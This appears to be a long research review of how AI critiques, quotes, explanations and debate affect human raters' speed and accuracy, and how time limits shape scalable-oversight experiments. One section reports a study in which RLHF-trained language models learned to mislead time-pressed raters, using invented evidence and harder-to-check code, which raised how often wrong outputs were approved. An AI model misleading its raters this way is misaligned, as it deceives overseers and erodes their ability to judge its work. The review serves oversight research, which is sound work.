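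A critic that only imitates the raters can still be useful. Two unassisted raters working separately would find a planted flaw up to 47% of the time between them if their misses were independent, though probably somewhat less often in practice because some flaws are hard for everyone. They would need more than 12 minutes in total. One assisted rater found the flaw 45% of the time in about half as long. By this measure, the critic helped roughly as much as a second rater would.

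Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the most common type was omission. Major flaws, critical flaws and inaccuracies also increased, but by less. The researchers note that some of the flaws assisted raters recorded were nit-picky. The fall from 8.5 to 4.8 minutes per flaw therefore exaggerates the benefit for an operation that only cares about serious errors. The planted flaws are better evidence because the writers had instructions to make them severe, although the writer of the Azerbaijan summary graded the error about judges as minor.

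Saunders and colleagues attribute the lack of a speed-up to the task, which raters could finish in ten minutes or less, leaving little time to save. That is plausible, but a harder task would not necessarily show a saving. A good critique can save more time when flaws take longer to find, but harder material can also make each critique slower to check. The researchers warn that even their positive results might not carry over to harder tasks.

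### Later work

In a later OpenAI project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors did a much longer task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of around fifty minutes to review each example. In the assisted condition, the review form already contained an AI critic's comments, which contractors could keep, delete or edit. Contractors often kept or deleted comments, and less often added new ones.

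The assisted contractors wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the critic's own, but more than those of unassisted contractors. These results do not include how long the reviews took, so they do not show whether a fifty-minute task leaves more room to save time.

The results from McAleese and colleagues suggest why critiques might also help raters find more flaws on long tasks without saving time. Despite the fifty minutes, contractors without AI help made fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues consider these short reviews the main reason contractors caught fewer bugs than the critic, ahead of gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. If unassisted raters stop while many flaws remain, critiques will mostly add to their lists of flaws rather than replace a long search, since the raters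 were not doing one.

The same project compared critiques with a second human opinion. The researchers ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly for non-coding tasks, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Some of this gap is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

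A second look can also help by itself. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing lists of errors in translations. They changed their own lists least, other people's more, and automatic ones most. The results suggest that a main benefit of the second round was finding errors missed in the first. An experiment on critiques could ask some unassisted raters to recheck their own lists, to test how much of the gain comes from the second look alone. That group would take longer, which would make the time comparison fairer to the critiques.

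No one seems to have published a replication or reanalysis of the 2022 rating times. Saunders and colleagues warn that their setup may be difficult to repeat, since it requires large models, a lot of human data and several rounds of training. They released data from the experiment, which they describe as including the critiques that raters saw, used and wrote, the scores raters gave, and the planted flaws. Other researchers could use it to recheck which flaws raters found, but the description does not mention rating times. Testing whether four critiques really save half a minute would probably require a new experiment. If rating times varied as much as they did in 2022, that experiment would need about 3.3 times as many ratings per condition for a saving of 0.45 minutes to reach two standard errors.

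## Choosing what to show the rater

A critique can be a single sentence, or it can include quotations, reasoning, a verdict or a confidence score. Each addition gives the rater more to read, but some make the critique quicker to check. In published experiments, AI assistance shortened some checking tasks by a quarter or more and lengthened others, and the format explains part of the difference.

### What each format adds

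The table uses the earlier example of a summary that says soldiers took away a girl's mother, when the passage says they came for her father. The wording of the assistance is invented.

| Format | What the rater sees | Effect on reading and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Bare critique | "The soldiers came for the father, not the mother." | Almost nothing to read, but the rater has to find the place in the passage |
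| Critique with a quote | The same sentence, plus the line about the father and a link to it | One more line to read, and no need to look for the place |
| Evidence without a verdict | Only the line about the father | The rater has to work out what is wrong, if anything |
| Verdict with reasoning | "Inaccurate", followed by a paragraph explaining why | More to read, but the rater can accept it without checking |
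| Confidence score | "Inaccurate (85% confident)" | Little to read, but the rater has to decide how much weight to give the number |
| Two opposed arguments | One paragraph arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" | Twice the text, and the rater may still need the passage to decide between them |

Quotes and links reduce the checking time v in the time equation, while long explanations increase it. A verdict can reduce both checking and searching to almost nothing if the rater believes it. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described the resulting trade-off before her team had results to share. A format may be more helpful but also more leading, meaning it pushes raters towards the AI's answer even when it is wrong.

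### One assistant in nine formats

In the experiment that followed, Jain and colleagues compared nine formats of AI assistance against no assistance, using the earlier task of fact-checking single chatbot sentences. The AI assistant split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave an overall judgment. Its confidence score was the share of repeated attempts that led to the same judgment.

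The researchers varied which parts of this output raters saw across ten groups. One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected quotes, which the researchers call evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, judgments and confidence scores. A "debate" group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The tenth group worked unassisted. Each group had about 72 paid online raters, who rated about 36 sentences each.

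The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident and, as described earlier, less accurate than unassisted raters.

Every format increased the average time per sentence. Search results alone took the longest, possibly because they contained the most text and raters read them carefully when they had nothing else. The selected quotes also added a lot of time, perhaps because more raters opened the linked websites. Confidence scores seemed to slow raters further. Jain and colleagues describe these differences as trends and do not report statistical tests for them. Assisted raters also answered a question about how helpful the assistance was, which probably accounts for a few seconds of the increase. All nine assisted groups answered it, so it can't explain why some formats took longer than others.

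Only search results with evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. The paper gives the unassisted figure as 67.3% in its appendix and 69.3% in a caption. The lower figure fits the other results. Unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the assistant judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Weighting these by the assistant's accuracy of 60.5% gives 67.4%.

This six-point gain is promising but uncertain. Its p-value is 0.023, but the researchers compared nine formats with the same unassisted group. If no format had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would still be about one in five.

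The gain is also small compared with the time it might take to read the evidence. Raters with evidence gave 1.09 times as many correct answers per 100 sentences as unassisted raters, so if the evidence lengthened each rating by more than 9%, they gave fewer correct answers per hour. Even then, the evidence may be worth showing where errors have serious consequences.

### When the assistant is wrong

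The most persuasive formats improved raters' accuracy the most when the assistant was right and reduced it the most when the assistant was wrong. The table shows how often raters answered correctly in each case.

| Shown to the rater | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | about 45% |

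The 45% is calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Over-reliance was also statistically significant when raters saw the reasoning, the judgments, and a confidence score, and when they saw only the overall judgment and a confidence score. The overall judgment alone did not significantly reduce accuracy.

Neither search results alone nor the debate helped raters when the assistant was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored both. That seems unlikely for the search results, since raters spent more time with them than with any other format. They probably read the results but learned little from them.

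These figures can help estimate when to show raters the assistant's judgments. If the percentages in the table held for other items, evidence with reasoning and judgments would produce more correct ratings than evidence alone once the assistant was right on about 74% of items. The researchers found that some other formats did better than evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But where the assistant is nearly always right, its rating may be good enough without a human check, which is why Jain and colleagues sent only the uncertain sentences to people.

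### Bonuses and practice

In a further test, raters received a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. The bonus seemed to slow them by about the same amount of time with and without assistance. It did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 68.9% for unassisted raters and from 73.3% to 72.4% for raters with evidence.

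Unassisted raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the assistant had misjudged, so the additional time had some benefit. Among raters who could earn the bonus, those with evidence were only 3.5 points more accurate than those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did not stop raters from over-relying on the assistant's reasoning and judgments. The assisted bonus groups worked a week after the others, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

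Evidence no longer made a significant difference once raters had practice. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, about the same as the earlier raters had achieved with evidence. Raters who saw the assistant's complete output, including its confidence, were less accurate, at 70.0%. Some of the improvement in unassisted accuracy may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

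The study also reports that people completed 25.2 ratings per hour in the first wave, 14.2 in the second and 13.0 in the third. These figures do not measure the effect of assistance, because the waves also differed in other ways. In the first wave, raters worked unassisted on all 1,918 sentences. In the second, they rated only 611 sentences on which the assistant had relatively low confidence, and nine of the ten groups had assistance. The third wave returned to the full set, but the raters were more practised and three of the four groups had assistance. Testing whether assistance made rating slower requires comparing groups that rated the same sentences in the same wave.

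### Faster checks of court files

Reviewers in a later study became faster and more accurate with AI assistance. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested it on debt collection cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, made because the other side did not respond. Before granting one, a court in Los Angeles must check that the documents meet legal requirements. For example, they must show when the debtor last paid, and the company must have sued within four years of that date.

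The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and decided whether each one met seven separate requirements. The files averaged 55 pages. The assistant gave a recommendation and a short explanation with quotes from the file, and students could open the page where each quote appeared.

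With the assistant, the average review time per requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%, and accuracy rose by 5.3 points. Both differences are well beyond what chance would explain. Unassisted students therefore spent about 49 seconds per requirement, and the assistant saved about a minute and a half on a case with seven requirements.

The time saved varied between requirements. Students spent 34% less time checking the date of the last payment, 31% less on the debtor's address, 30% less on the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and 30% less on the required sworn declaration. Worledge and colleagues point out that unassisted reviewers have to go through several pages for all four. The time saved was only 7% for the debtor's agreement to the debt, which reviewers can check in one narrow part of the file, and 18% for the chain of companies that had owned the debt, which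 takes more reasoning. Neither of these smaller savings was statistically significant.

Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unassisted students had avoided. The assistant alone was more accurate than unassisted students on all seven requirements, so even students who trusted it too much would often have been right. The cases contained few defects, and none for two requirements, so much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, and the study is less informative about whether faster reviewers miss defects.

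### Less time spent on recording

AI assistance can also save time by filling in the rater's form. In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight experts who labelled opinions in restaurant reviews. For "The pizza was delicious", an expert marks "pizza" as the thing being judged and "delicious" as the opinion, then chooses a category and says whether the opinion is positive. In one session, a language model suggested these labels and the experts could correct them. In the other, they labelled different examples without suggestions. The researchers varied which session came first.

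The average time per example fell 30%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. The estimate is imprecise because there were only eight annotators, and the 95% confidence interval for the time saved is about 4 to 17 seconds. Since the texts were short, most of the saving probably came from not having to mark phrases and choose from menus. But Hellwig and colleagues measured only speed in this test. Annotators may have saved some of the time by accepting wrong suggestions.

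AI error marks in translations saved less time, about 10% per segment in the study by Zouhar and colleagues described earlier. How long each translator took depended partly on how much they edited the AI's marks. Changing an error's severity took one click, but moving a mark meant deleting it and making a new one. Translators moved about 13% of the marks by five characters or fewer, although the exact position did not affect the final score. The researchers suggest telling translators to leave approximately correct marks alone, which would reduce the time spent recording errors without changing the software.

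Translators who saw the AI's marks kept looking for errors that the software had missed. To test this, the researchers inserted obvious nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. Translators with the AI's marks flagged 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for translators without them. The result may not apply to subtler mistranslations.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reported that marks from high-quality AI systems improved the accuracy of translation ratings at no additional human annotation cost. The researchers measured this improvement against error lists that people had already revised. This is more evidence that AI marks can improve quality without making the work longer, but it does not show that they save time.

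Asking raters for less detail may save more time than adding AI assistance. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) compared two ways of rating translations, both without AI. The median time per paragraph was 38 seconds when annotators had to classify the type of each error and 29 seconds when they didn't. If raters are filling in categories that nobody uses, an operation can remove those categories before it tests critiques.

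### Explanations or source passages

An explanation is much faster to read than the evidence behind it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people try to write claims that mislead others. Each of five groups saw a different form of assistance and had no time limit.

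| Shown to the worker | Minutes per claim | Accuracy | Accuracy when the AI explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | – | 59% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia paragraphs | 2.53 | 73% | 54% |
| One AI explanation | 1.01 | 74% | 35% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 2.7 | – | 43% |

The explanation came from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. Workers who saw it were about as accurate as those who saw the paragraphs and needed 60% less time. The ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, which would take about eight minutes to read, so the workers who saw them must have skimmed.

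Workers seem to have saved much of this time by trusting the explanations. They spent similar amounts of time on right and wrong explanations, and often followed the wrong ones. They made about as many errors as the workers given paragraphs, but more of their errors were on claims that the AI had misjudged. This matters if an operation uses a majority vote, because raters who see the same wrong explanation will tend to make the same mistake.

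Si and colleagues also tested showing workers two opposing explanations, one arguing that a claim was true and one that it was false. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation had been right. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. The supporting explanation repeated this, and the opposing one correctly ranked him fifth. A worker without access to the sources could not tell which number was right. The debate format in the later experiment by Jain and colleagues had a similar weakness, and it contained twice as much text as any other format.

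Useful sources seem to make people more careful. In a small preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people answering factual questions with ChatGPT relied less on incorrect answers when the sources provided helpful information. Shortening the sources is a compromise. *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) compared workers who read full-length evidence with those who read AI summaries of it. The summaries saved time and reduced the estimated cost of 6,000 judgments by 13%, from £1,716 to £1,486.

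### Why some assistance saves time

These results suggest that assistance saves time when the question is closed and the tool points the rater to the evidence, and adds time when it gives the rater more to read. A closed question has a fixed set of answers, such as satisfied or not satisfied, so the rater can stop after choosing one. The table compares this explanation with the results.

| Task | Closed question? | Effect on reading | Time per item |
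|---|---|---|---|
| Checking court files with cited quotes | Yes | Replaces much of a search through 55 pages | 26% less |
| Labelling restaurant reviews with suggestions | No, but the text is short | Adds little | 30% less |
| Marking translation errors with AI marks | No | Adds little | 10% less |
| Judging claims with an explanation instead of paragraphs | Yes | Removes most of the text | 60% less |
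| Judging claims with paragraphs added to an explanation | Yes | Adds nearly 1,900 words | From 1.0 to 2.7 minutes |
| Judging single chatbot sentences with AI assistance | Yes | Adds quotes, web results or reasoning in most formats | More in every format |

The court study provides some of the best support, because the same students used the same assistant for every requirement and saved the most time where the evidence was spread over several pages. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues summarise, AI highlighting reduced the time law students needed for a task with legal complaints by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time. In OpenAI's summary project, clickable quotations saved raters a little under a minute.

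The chatbot sentences are the main exception. The question was closed and several formats included selected quotes, but raters still became slower. Even the overall judgment alone slowed them, though it added almost no text. One likely reason is that the web, unlike a court file, is practically endless, so a rater with a relevant quote from one website can always look for a better source. The researchers had also selected sentences that the assistant was unsure about, so its quotes may often not have been enough to settle the question. Finding evidence for raters therefore probably saves time only if that evidence is enough for them to reach a decision.

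The assistant's accuracy could also explain the pattern. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people in the court study and the true-or-false experiment, where people became faster, and less accurate on the difficult chatbot sentences, where they became slower. Raters may work faster when the AI usually gives them a correct answer to accept. The published results cannot separate these explanations, because the times for chatbot sentences cover only sentences on which the assistant was unsure.

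A rating operation could test links to the relevant text by giving two groups of raters the same critiques and including the links for only one group. If the links help because they shorten the search for evidence, raters should save time on both valid and invalid critiques. If raters treat a link as a sign that the critique is reliable, they will probably accept more invalid ones.

### Choosing the number and format

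An operation can choose its critiques in the following steps.

1. Decide when raters may stop. If they only need to judge whether an output is acceptable, put the most serious critiques first and let raters stop once they have confirmed a flaw that settles the matter. If they have to list every flaw, expect longer lists more than shorter times.

2. Start with one-sentence critiques, each with an exact quote and a link to its place in the source. For an alleged omission, link to the event that the output leaves out. Leave out critiques that say something never happens in a long source, unless the raters already know the source or the possible flaw is serious enough to justify a long check.

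3. Choose the number by comparing the value of each critique with its checking cost. Let q be the chance that a critique points out a real flaw that the rater would otherwise have missed and now accepts. Let B be the number of rater minutes the operation is willing to spend on finding one more flaw, v the checking time and w the recording time. Showing the critique is worthwhile if

   q·(B − w) > v

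If B is 8 minutes and w is half a minute, a critique that takes 15 seconds to check is worth showing when q is above about 3%. The threshold rises to 13% if checking takes one minute and to 67% if it takes five. A pilot with flaws known in advance can provide an estimate of q for each position in the list of critiques. Once the inequality no longer holds, further critiques are not worth adding. For short summaries, the limit may well be eight, since raters in the OpenAI project recorded more flaws with eight critiques than with four, although four may have been slightly faster.

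4. Add reasoning or an overall verdict only if the AI is clearly more accurate than the raters on the items they actually receive. A critique already claims that something is wrong, so raters who accept too many false ones may do better with the quotes alone. Try opposed arguments only if that does not help and wrong ratings are costly, because they take longer to read and can make raters doubt correct critiques.

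5. Use confidence scores to sort critiques and remove weak ones, but do not show them to raters by default. In the Google DeepMind experiment, displayed scores seemed to slow raters without making them significantly more accurate.

6. Compare the chosen format with a simpler one and with no assistance, assigning raters at random and measuring both time and detection rate. If raters work under time pressure, test the format under the same pressure. Repeat the comparison with new and experienced raters every few months. If experienced raters find as many flaws without critiques, stop showing critiques to them, which also saves the time spent on checking.

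## Setting time limits in experiments

Without a time limit, critiques may make raters finish sooner, find more flaws, or both. With a time limit, if everyone works until the time runs out, raters with and without critiques spend the same number of minutes per item, and the experimenter can compare the flaws they find.

### Two reasons to limit time

Some experimenters limit time to match the conditions raters work under. Raters may have quotas or be paid per item, so they can't search for flaws as long as participants in an unhurried study can. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that much of the feedback developers use comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each evaluation. Critiques that help raters with more time might not help these users.

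Experimenters also use time limits to make raters less informed than a reference group. Developers want to know whether AI assistance helps people judge outputs that they can't judge reliably alone, but they can't tell whether it helped if nobody knows the right verdict. Experimenters can instead choose a task that people do well given plenty of time, give the raters only a few minutes, and score their verdicts against those of people who had more time.

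This approach, known as sandwiching, goes back to a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts judge how well the participants did only at the end. Cotra's example was whether people without medical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

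In 2022, Saunders and colleagues described an experiment in which less knowledgeable people would rate with critiques and more knowledgeable people would supply the correct verdicts. They suggested creating this difference in knowledge by limiting the raters' time or hiring raters without expertise, in an appendix they labelled highly speculative. Their own experiment used planted flaws instead, so it needed no time limit.

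A time limit is easier to arrange than a difference in expertise, because the same pool of people can make both the hurried and the careful judgments, as long as nobody judges the same item twice. But a lack of time limits raters differently than a lack of knowledge does. Someone with five minutes and a long story can still look up any single sentence, while someone who knows no chemistry may be unable to check a claim about a reaction even in an hour. Results from time-limited raters are therefore more informative about long sources than about specialised ones.

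### Five minutes for a long story

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, tested the approach in 2022 with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The passages were short stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, enough to read about a quarter of the story at a typical speed. In the assisted condition, they could also chat with a language model that had the story in its context. Like raters using AI critiques, these participants had to decide when to believe the AI, although they were answering questions rather than rating outputs.

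| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone, five minutes | 48.6% |
| AI model alone | 59.2% |
| AI model alone, using the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 66.9% |
| People with the AI model, five minutes | 76.8% |
| Four people with the AI model, combined by a weighted vote | 86.0% |
| People without a time limit | 93.5% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The assistant closed about 63% of the gap between individuals with a time limit and people without one. When answers were combined by weighted vote, it closed about 83% of the gap, since four unassisted people voting together reached only 50%.

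These percentages come from four people, each of whom answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The practice they gained in the first set should have favoured the unassisted condition, although they may also have become tired. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which helped participants learn when to trust the model, but raters in a real operation seldom get such feedback.

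Bowman and colleagues also excluded a fifth participant, who got 89% right without the assistant and seemed to be an unusually fast reader. Including this person would have raised the unassisted average to about 57%. The exclusion follows from the design, since a five-minute limit does not make raters less informed if they can read the story in that time. But it also removed the participant least likely to benefit from the assistant.

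The limit also seems to have changed how people used the model. In a second task, with exam questions and no timer, participants averaged 10.9 turns of conversation per question and restarted the conversation twice. Some restarted between answer options and asked about each one separately, to see whether the model contradicted itself. With the timed stories, participants averaged 6.3 turns and almost never restarted. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the time limit may be why participants tended not to use this strategy with the stories. A tight limit can thus make assistance look more valuable by handicapping people who work without it, while discouraging people who have it from checking what the model tells them.

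The large gain depended on a time limit that made people less accurate than the model. Assistance helped much less where raters were more accurate than the AI, as on the difficult sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues. A current model would probably answer more of the story questions correctly by itself than the 2022 model did. If it did as well as unhurried readers, the task would no longer be suitable for sandwiching.

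### When arguments did not help

Two other experiments from 2022 used the same kind of stories and found no benefit from written arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story. Others also saw short excerpts supporting each answer, linked to their places in the story, and a third group saw the excerpts and an argument for each answer. People wrote all the arguments, including those for the wrong answers.

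| Shown to the worker | Correct answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and excerpts | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The times cover all of the questions, but the accuracy figures cover only about half, the largest group for which the researchers give separate results. The excerpts made workers more accurate and about 22% faster. The arguments slowed them by a few seconds and did not improve their accuracy. This fits the experience of participants in the Anthropic experiment, one of whom said the most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quote from the story. When time is short, help with finding the right passage seems to be more useful than help with interpreting it.

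Most workers submitted before the 90 seconds were up, though the limit may have made them hurry. They may also have moved on early because they were paid per question. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, after some workers complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. The longer limits made little difference, and the improvement was mainly among workers who saw only the story. The researchers concluded that the arguments probably didn't fail for lack of reading time, but acknowledged that even 120 seconds might have been too short.

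Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues chose the time limit more carefully for their next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), in which each argument also received a counter-argument. In a pilot, judges read the arguments without a time limit and then had up to five minutes with the story. Among the more accurate half of the judges, the median time was 73 seconds for the first round of arguments and 117 seconds for the story. A quarter of judgements took more than 101 seconds for the arguments, and a quarter took more than 195 seconds for the story. These two times add up to 296 seconds, so the researchers set the limit at five minutes per judgement.

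This method measures how long people need for each part of the task and allows extra time for slower judgements. However, it used the best judges' times, so slower people might have found the limit tight.

The arguments still did not help. Judges who saw only excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% when they also saw arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward judges for abstaining if unsure, accuracy was again two to three points lower with arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judges without arguments had the same five minutes and could spend all of it on the story, so the arguments apparently helped no more than the reading they replaced.

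Later evidence on debate is more favourable, but it comes from a language model acting as the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was right 82.5% of the time after a debate and 73.5% after hearing one AI argue for a single answer, on questions that the arguing model would have answered correctly itself. On questions it would have answered incorrectly, the figures were 65.7% and 56.7%. A second turn of debate again did not measurably improve accuracy. The study compared debate with one-sided arguments, not with excerpts alone, and a model does not run short of reading time as people do. The result therefore does not show that five minutes with a debate would help a human rater more than five minutes with the source.

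### Raters under a limit without critiques

The 2024 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues shows how easily hurried raters can approve wrong outputs. The researchers trained language models to score well on a stand-in for human ratings. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after this training, without the help of critiques. On QuALITY, 35 raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, after seeing the model's answer and its argument. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

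The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. According to the paper's summary, it rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 percentage points on programming.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
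| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Raters accepted 59% more wrong answers in the first row and 62% more wrong programs in the last, though the models had barely become more accurate. Some of the wrong answers were harder to spot because they came with invented evidence or more consistent arguments. The wrong programs were harder to read and passed the raters' own tests more often.

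Wen and colleagues took their three-minute and ten-minute limits from earlier studies. They cite Parrish and colleagues, among others, for the three-minute limit, although Parrish and colleagues had used limits of 90 seconds and five minutes. The ten-minute limit came from a 2016 study of debugging. Wen and colleagues describe their limits as reasonable but not generous. Since they tested only one limit per task, their results don't show how many of the false positives would have disappeared with more time.

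Raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after the training. On programming, they averaged 540 seconds before and 558 seconds after, close to the 600-second limit. The researchers rightly take this as evidence that raters had not become lazier. But when nearly everyone works up to the limit, rating time no longer measures whether outputs have become harder to check. If a rater needed three minutes for the earlier answers and would have needed eight for the later ones, the recorded time would be three minutes for both.

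Time pressure probably does not fully explain why raters defer to wrong AI assistance, since workers in the experiment by Si and colleagues often followed wrong AI explanations even though they had no time limit. An operation that gives its raters more time should still check how often they defer to wrong assistance.

### Ten minutes for a whole collection

A time limit can also cover a set of outputs, so that raters decide which ones to open. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) used such a limit to test a tool for examining AI-written explanations of answers about images. The tool showed automated quality scores for thousands of explanations in interactive charts, which users could filter to find suspicious cases. It also showed the evidence behind each score, but it did not write critiques.

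Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used this tool and a spreadsheet-style display of the same information for ten minutes each, in varying order. They flagged an average of 2.44 potential problems with the tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The difference was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47), so the true benefit could be close to zero. Participants opened about the same number of examples with each (6.25 and 5.56) and reported nearly the same workload on the NASA-TLX. The tool seems to have led them to more promising examples without making them work through examples much faster.

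The researchers counted every problem participants raised and did not independently verify them, so some of the additional problems may be false alarms. Participants also had to think aloud, which used up some of the ten minutes in both conditions.

Hossain and colleagues expect the tool's benefit to grow with practice, because participants spent part of the session learning how it worked. One participant said that finding problem cases was easy once they had figured out how. This is plausible, but a single ten-minute session can't confirm it. If learning takes four minutes, that is 40% of a ten-minute session but less than 7% of an hour-long one. Testing several session lengths, or repeating the session on another day, would show how much the learning time matters.

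### How one limit can create or hide a benefit

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose every summary has one planted flaw and raters first read for two minutes. The unassisted rater then searches for the flaw, and the earlier search formula gives the chance of finding it, with κ set to five minutes. The assisted rater spends one minute reading eight critiques and one minute looking them up, then searches for the remaining time. The critiques include the planted flaw 60% of the time, and the rater always recognises it after looking it up. Recording takes no time.

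| Time limit | Flaw found, unassisted | Flaw found, assisted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 18% | 0% | −18 |
| 4 minutes | 33% | 60% | +27 |
| 6 minutes | 55% | 73% | +18 |
| 12 minutes | 86% | 92% | +5 |
| 20 minutes | 97% | 98% | +1 |

An experimenter who tests only a three-minute limit would conclude that critiques are harmful, because time runs out before the assisted rater has checked any of them. At four minutes, critiques nearly double the detection rate, and at 20 minutes they make little difference because almost everyone finds the flaw without them. Real raters with three minutes might accept the critiques unchecked, in which case they would find more planted flaws than the table shows but also record more invalid ones.

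The number of minutes that the critiques are worth is much more stable in this example. Let c be the chance that the critiques include the flaw. For limits of four minutes or more, an unassisted rater needs this much extra time to reach the same detection rate as an assisted one:

κ·ln(1 / (1 − c)) − m·v

The first term is the search time that the critiques replace, and the second is the time needed to check them. With the numbers above, the difference is 4.6 − 2, or about 2.6 minutes. Assisted raters find 60% of the flaws in four minutes, and unassisted raters would need about 6.6 minutes to match them.

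A calculated time saving depends on the assumed search curve, and real flaws vary in how hard they are to find. Experimenters can instead measure unassisted detection at several time limits and draw a line through the results to estimate how long unassisted raters would need to match the assisted ones. Expressing the difference in detection as time saved makes it easier to compare with the cost of the critiques. The Anthropic experiment would have needed a few unassisted groups with limits between five minutes and half an hour to provide this estimate.

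### Choosing the limits

The experimenter should first run a pilot with no time limit, using the same kind of raters, pay and items as the main experiment. Some raters should work with critiques and some without, and the rating tool should log how long raters with critiques spend reading them before turning to the source. The pilot should also test whether unhurried raters are accurate enough to serve as the reference. If they find only half of the planted flaws, extra time alone is not enough, and the experimenter needs another source of correct answers.

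Researchers can then set the limits around the median unassisted time, for example at half the median, the median itself and twice the median. With a median of six minutes, similar to the average in the OpenAI summary experiment, the limits would be three, six and twelve minutes. If the experiment is meant to imitate a real operation, one limit should match the time that its raters have. Adding a group with no limit shows whether the longest limit still constrains raters.

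The time limit has to include the time spent reading critiques. In the pilot for the two-turn debates, the first arguments took a median of 73 seconds to read. If judges had read them before the five-minute clock started, those judges would have worked for more than six minutes in total, and any gain could have come from the extra minute. Instructions and questions that are the same for everyone can come before the clock starts, as they did in the 90-second experiment.

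Raters given the same time limit may still spend different amounts of time. If assisted raters stop after four of six minutes and unassisted raters use all six, the comparison combines the time saved with a difference in detection. The experimenter should report the median time and the share of raters who reached the limit in each condition. The median is still usable if more than half the raters in a condition finish early, but the mean is too low if the limit cuts off any slow ratings.

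What happens when time runs out also affects the results. In the 90-second experiment, the story and the assistance disappeared, and workers then had another 30 seconds to choose an answer. A missing answer counted as wrong. In the Anthropic experiment, the tool submitted whichever answer the participant had selected when time ran out. When raters list flaws, it makes sense to keep everything they have recorded and let them finish the sentence they are typing, because otherwise slow typing looks like poor reading. Raters should know the limit in advance, see the remaining time, and practise on a few items that don't count.

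Each rater can work through a block of items under one time limit before moving to a block with a different limit, which avoids constant changes of pace. The order of the blocks should vary between raters. Researchers need to set the rules for excluding unusually fast readers before they know the results.

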